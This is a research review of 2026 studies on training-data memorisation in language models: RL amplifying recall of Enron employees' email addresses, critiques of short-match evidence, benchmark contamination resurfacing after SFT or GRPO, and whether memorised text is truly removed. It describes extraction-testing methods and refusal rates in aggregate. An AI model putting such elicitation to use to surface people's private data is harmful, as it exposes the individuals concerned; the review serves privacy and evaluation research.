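A US federal regulator published a large archive of Enron employees' emails while investigating the energy company. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, took 200 names and email addresses from this archive, after discarding addresses that follow a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, because a model could work these out without memorising them. As a control, they invented 100 employees whose addresses combined a fragment of the name with a two-digit number.

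They then trained three instruct models with GRPO on 1,052 short factual questions about obscure subjects, with answers from Wikipedia. None of the questions involved an email address. Before and after this training, they asked each model for each of the 200 addresses in five wordings, ten times per wording, and counted an address as recalled if it appeared in any of the replies. In a second test, they asked the models to list Enron addresses, using prompts that named no one.

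| Model | Recalled out of 200, before / after | Real addresses listed with nobody named, before / after | Refusal rate when asked about a named person, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1 / 10 | 0 / 16 | 86.3% / 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 10 / 27 | 5 / 65 | 12.9% / 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 / 74 | 50 / 83 | 8.8% / 8.8% |

The share of the 200 addresses recalled rose from 0.5% to 5.0% for Qwen3 8B, from 5.0% to 13.5% for Qwen3.5 and from 15.5% to 37.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. No model produced any of the invented addresses.

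DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often after training as before, so fewer refusals cannot explain its gain. They probably explain little of Qwen3.5's gain either, since it answered only about 6% more often but recalled 2.7 times as many addresses. Qwen3 8B is harder to judge because it refused most requests, and all nine of its extra addresses could belong to people it had previously refused to discuss.

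The trained models may still give the right address only rarely. If a model gives the address in 0.1% of its replies, the chance that at least one of 50 replies contains it is about 5%. If training raises the rate to 2%, that chance rises to about 64%, although on average 49 of the 50 replies are still wrong. Reinforcement learning most likely produces this gain by making the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, as Yang and colleagues found for ordinary facts.

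Zhang and Mireshghallah describe their training questions as free of personally identifiable information, but the example they print asks for the birthday of a named person. That date is public, but training on many such questions still gives a model practice in recalling personal details about little-known people, which is closer to recalling their email addresses than answering general trivia is. Training only on questions about rivers or chemical elements would show how far the effect spreads.

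### Whether the prompt supplies the answer

An email address is very short for evidence of memorisation. Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a model can produce shorter matches by chance or assemble them from words in the prompt. Cooper accepts that many short matches could together be valid evidence, but only if researchers run the same test on material the model cannot have memorised.

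Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of personal data are guesses of this kind. They measure how much of the answer $s$ is already in the prompt $p$ with

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

For email addresses, they compute the overlap with the prompt separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose Jane Doe's Gmail address is her full name, and the prompt contains her name and the word "email". All seven letters of the name are in the prompt, and so are four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is 11/12, or 0.92, and a model could easily guess the address without having seen it.

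They tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. When given the 100 tokens that precede each address in the training data, the largest model completed 527 addresses correctly, about 1.1% of the total. The addresses it completed had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it missed, and it completed almost none with an overlap below 0.5. At the same level of overlap, it completed addresses from outside its training data about as often as those inside it, which is strong evidence that most of its successes were guesses.

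Luo and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-J 6B, on the Enron emails. It produced 333 addresses when prompted with the preceding text, but only 28 when prompted with little more than the person's name. With the preceding text, the average overlap was 0.77 for the addresses it produced and 0.55 for those it missed.

Zhang and Mireshghallah reply that their second test avoids the problem, because a prompt that names nobody contains no clue to any particular address. DeepSeek-V3.1 listed more real addresses after training, and the share of listed addresses that were real stayed at 82%. If it had simply started guessing more, that share should have fallen.

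This answers much of the objection, but the model could still have guessed some addresses in each test. The filter for standard patterns applied to the 200 addresses in the first test, whereas the second test apparently counted any address found in the archive. In the second test, a model that remembers an employee's name and the company's usual format could therefore build a real address without having memorised it. In the first test, some of the remaining addresses may still be guessable, such as those that use a nickname. The invented addresses are a weak check on such guesses, because a model that tries plausible variants of a name is unlikely to add the right two digits.

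The prompts were the same before and after training, so clues in them can explain the rise only if training made the models better at using those clues. Zhang and Mireshghallah could test this by reporting the rise separately for addresses with high and low overlap, and by counting only non-standard addresses in the lists. Luo and colleagues tested models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1 and did not post-train any of them. Their results are a good reason to distrust a raw count of leaked addresses, but do not show how much a large instruct model has memorised.

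### How far the email result goes

Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model's best checkpoint, chosen by its recall of the 200 addresses. A full run with their settings would produce about 65 checkpoints, so some of the reported gain is due to chance. At a recall of 0.37, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, and the best of 65 independent measurements would be about 8 points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and the names never change. Even after subtracting 8 points, most of DeepSeek-V3.1's gain of 21.5 points would remain. For Qwen3 8B, however, a true recall of five addresses could be measured as ten at the best checkpoint.

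The three models come from different families and had different training data, so the larger gains in the larger models may not be due to size. All the evidence also comes from one company's English emails and covers only email addresses. The results may differ for phone numbers and home addresses, especially if they appear only once or twice in the training data, whereas a person's email address can recur in the headers of many messages.

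The training, like many current recipes, used no KL penalty, so the experiment does not show whether one would have prevented the leak. It also did not include a comparison with SFT on the same questions, so the rise may come from further training on factual recall in general rather than from reinforcement learning in particular.

### Leaked test questions

Kocyigit and Yildirim did compare the two methods in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), using a different kind of memorised text, benchmark questions. These often end up in pretraining data because people post them on the web, and a model that has seen them may score higher than its ability warrants. The researchers added the questions to the pretraining data themselves, so they knew which models had seen them.

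They continued the pretraining of four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They trained two copies of each model, one with and one without the test questions of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks). Each test set appeared five times, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens. The difference between the two copies' scores is the advantage from the leaked questions.

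The advantage rose sharply when the model was trained on the leaked questions, especially for code, then faded over the remaining 23 billion training tokens. By the end it was close to zero, so comparing the two copies at that point would have revealed almost no sign of the leak.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both copies the same post-training, either SFT or GRPO, on the benchmarks' official training questions, which do not include the test questions. They also tested the models on two benchmarks they had not leaked, GSMPlus (altered versions of GSM8K problems) and HumanEval (a separate set of Python tasks).

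| Benchmarks | Advantage after continued pretraining | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked (GSM8K, MBPP) | Close to 0 | More than 2 points, with one exception | More than 2 points, and up to 4 |
| Not leaked (GSMPlus, HumanEval) | Close to 0 | Almost no change | Positive, but smaller than on the leaked tests |

SFT brought back more of the advantage from the leak than GRPO did in every model except the smallest Qwen model. That model gained less than 2 points from the leak after SFT on mathematics but 4 points after GRPO.

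These gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for two models that score around 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.8 points by the researchers' formula. Taken alone, most of the gaps could be due to chance. The better evidence is that almost all of them exceeded 2 points in the same direction, across two model families and two subjects. But the SFT and GRPO versions of a model share the same two pretraining runs, which the researchers did not repeat, so the results are not fully independent.

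After SFT, the leak helped only on the leaked questions, which suggests that the model was drawing on memorised questions rather than having become better at mathematics or programming. Kocyigit and Yildirim think GRPO turned part of what the models learned from the leak into more general skill. They suggest that the leaked questions were good practice material and that the models had seen them in the same format as the final test.

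GSMPlus is weak evidence for that view because its problems are edited versions of GSM8K problems. A model that remembers the original solution may need to change only a number or a step. The gain on HumanEval is stronger evidence, since its tasks do not derive from MBPP. In mathematics, the part of the advantage limited to the leaked test increased with model size after SFT but decreased with model size after GRPO.

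The experiment tested one fairly mild kind of leak, with five exact copies, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In practice, a popular benchmark may appear hundreds of times throughout pretraining, often reworded. The reinforcement learning used simple rules to score answers and their format, so training on human preferences could have a different effect.

In a second case, benchmark problems leaked into the training data by accident. Several researchers had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even after reinforcement learning with spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces these gains to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark that Qwen had already memorised. On a new benchmark without leaked problems, only rewards based on correct answers produced consistent improvement. Reinforcement learning can therefore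 raise scores by improving access to memorised answers, even when the reward is spurious.

### Hidden or removed

A model's weights can store a passage that its outputs do not reproduce, as Cooper points out. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that a base Llama model readily reproduces copyrighted books, while its instruct version hardly does. They conclude that the memorised text is still in the weights, although Cooper disputes the measure they used to calculate their percentages. *Memorization* (2025) likewise concludes that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model interacts with users and has little effect on what it has memorised.

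Fine-tuning can also lower extractability even when the model is not trained to refuse. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that the base model StarCoder2 3B had memorised 68.55% of the software licences in its test, and that the figure fell to 6.45% after fine-tuning. Extractability fell less for some other kinds of text. Across the models in that study, it dropped at first, then changed little with extra passes through the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning had been steadily overwriting the stored text, extractability should have kept falling. A quick change in what the model tends to write explains the pattern at least as well, though this does not prove that the licences are still stored.

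In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models, including the base version of Olmo 3 32B, against their complete training data. The models reproduced far less training text when continuing ordinary sentences than when continuing the openings of training documents, so a tester who used only ordinary sentences would have concluded that they rarely repeat their training data. With no prompt, they reproduced about as much as with those openings, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and training data. Most of that text was licences, code and templates.

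One of the three models was made by training another of them on a further 30 billion tokens, mostly Danish. This only modestly reduced how often it reproduced long passages of the original data word for word, whereas the advantage from leaked test questions had almost disappeared after 23 billion tokens. A third of the extra data came from the original collection, which may have reinforced the memorised text. Benchmark accuracy is also a poor test of memorisation, because a model can remember part of a solution and still get the final answer wrong.

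The leaked-question experiment suggests a stricter test of removal. Let $f$ be a model that trained on a passage and $f_0$ an otherwise identical model that did not. Give both the same further training $T$, on data that do not contain the passage, and compare how well they reproduce it:

$$\text{advantage}(T)=\text{score}\big(T(f)\big)-\text{score}\big(T(f_0)\big)$$

Kocyigit and Yildirim found an advantage close to zero with no further training, as if the questions had been removed. The advantage returned when the further training $T$ was SFT or GRPO, so some trace of the questions must have remained. If a developer has removed a passage, the advantage should stay near zero for every $T$. Several kinds of further training would test this much better than a single set of prompts.

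For large commercial models, the obstacle is obtaining $f_0$, because training a second model without one person's data would cost as much as training the first. Developers can approximate $f_0$ with material the model has never seen, such as invented people whose addresses have the same form as real ones. They would also need to repeat the check after each later round of training, since DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate did not indicate that its recall of the email addresses had more than doubled.
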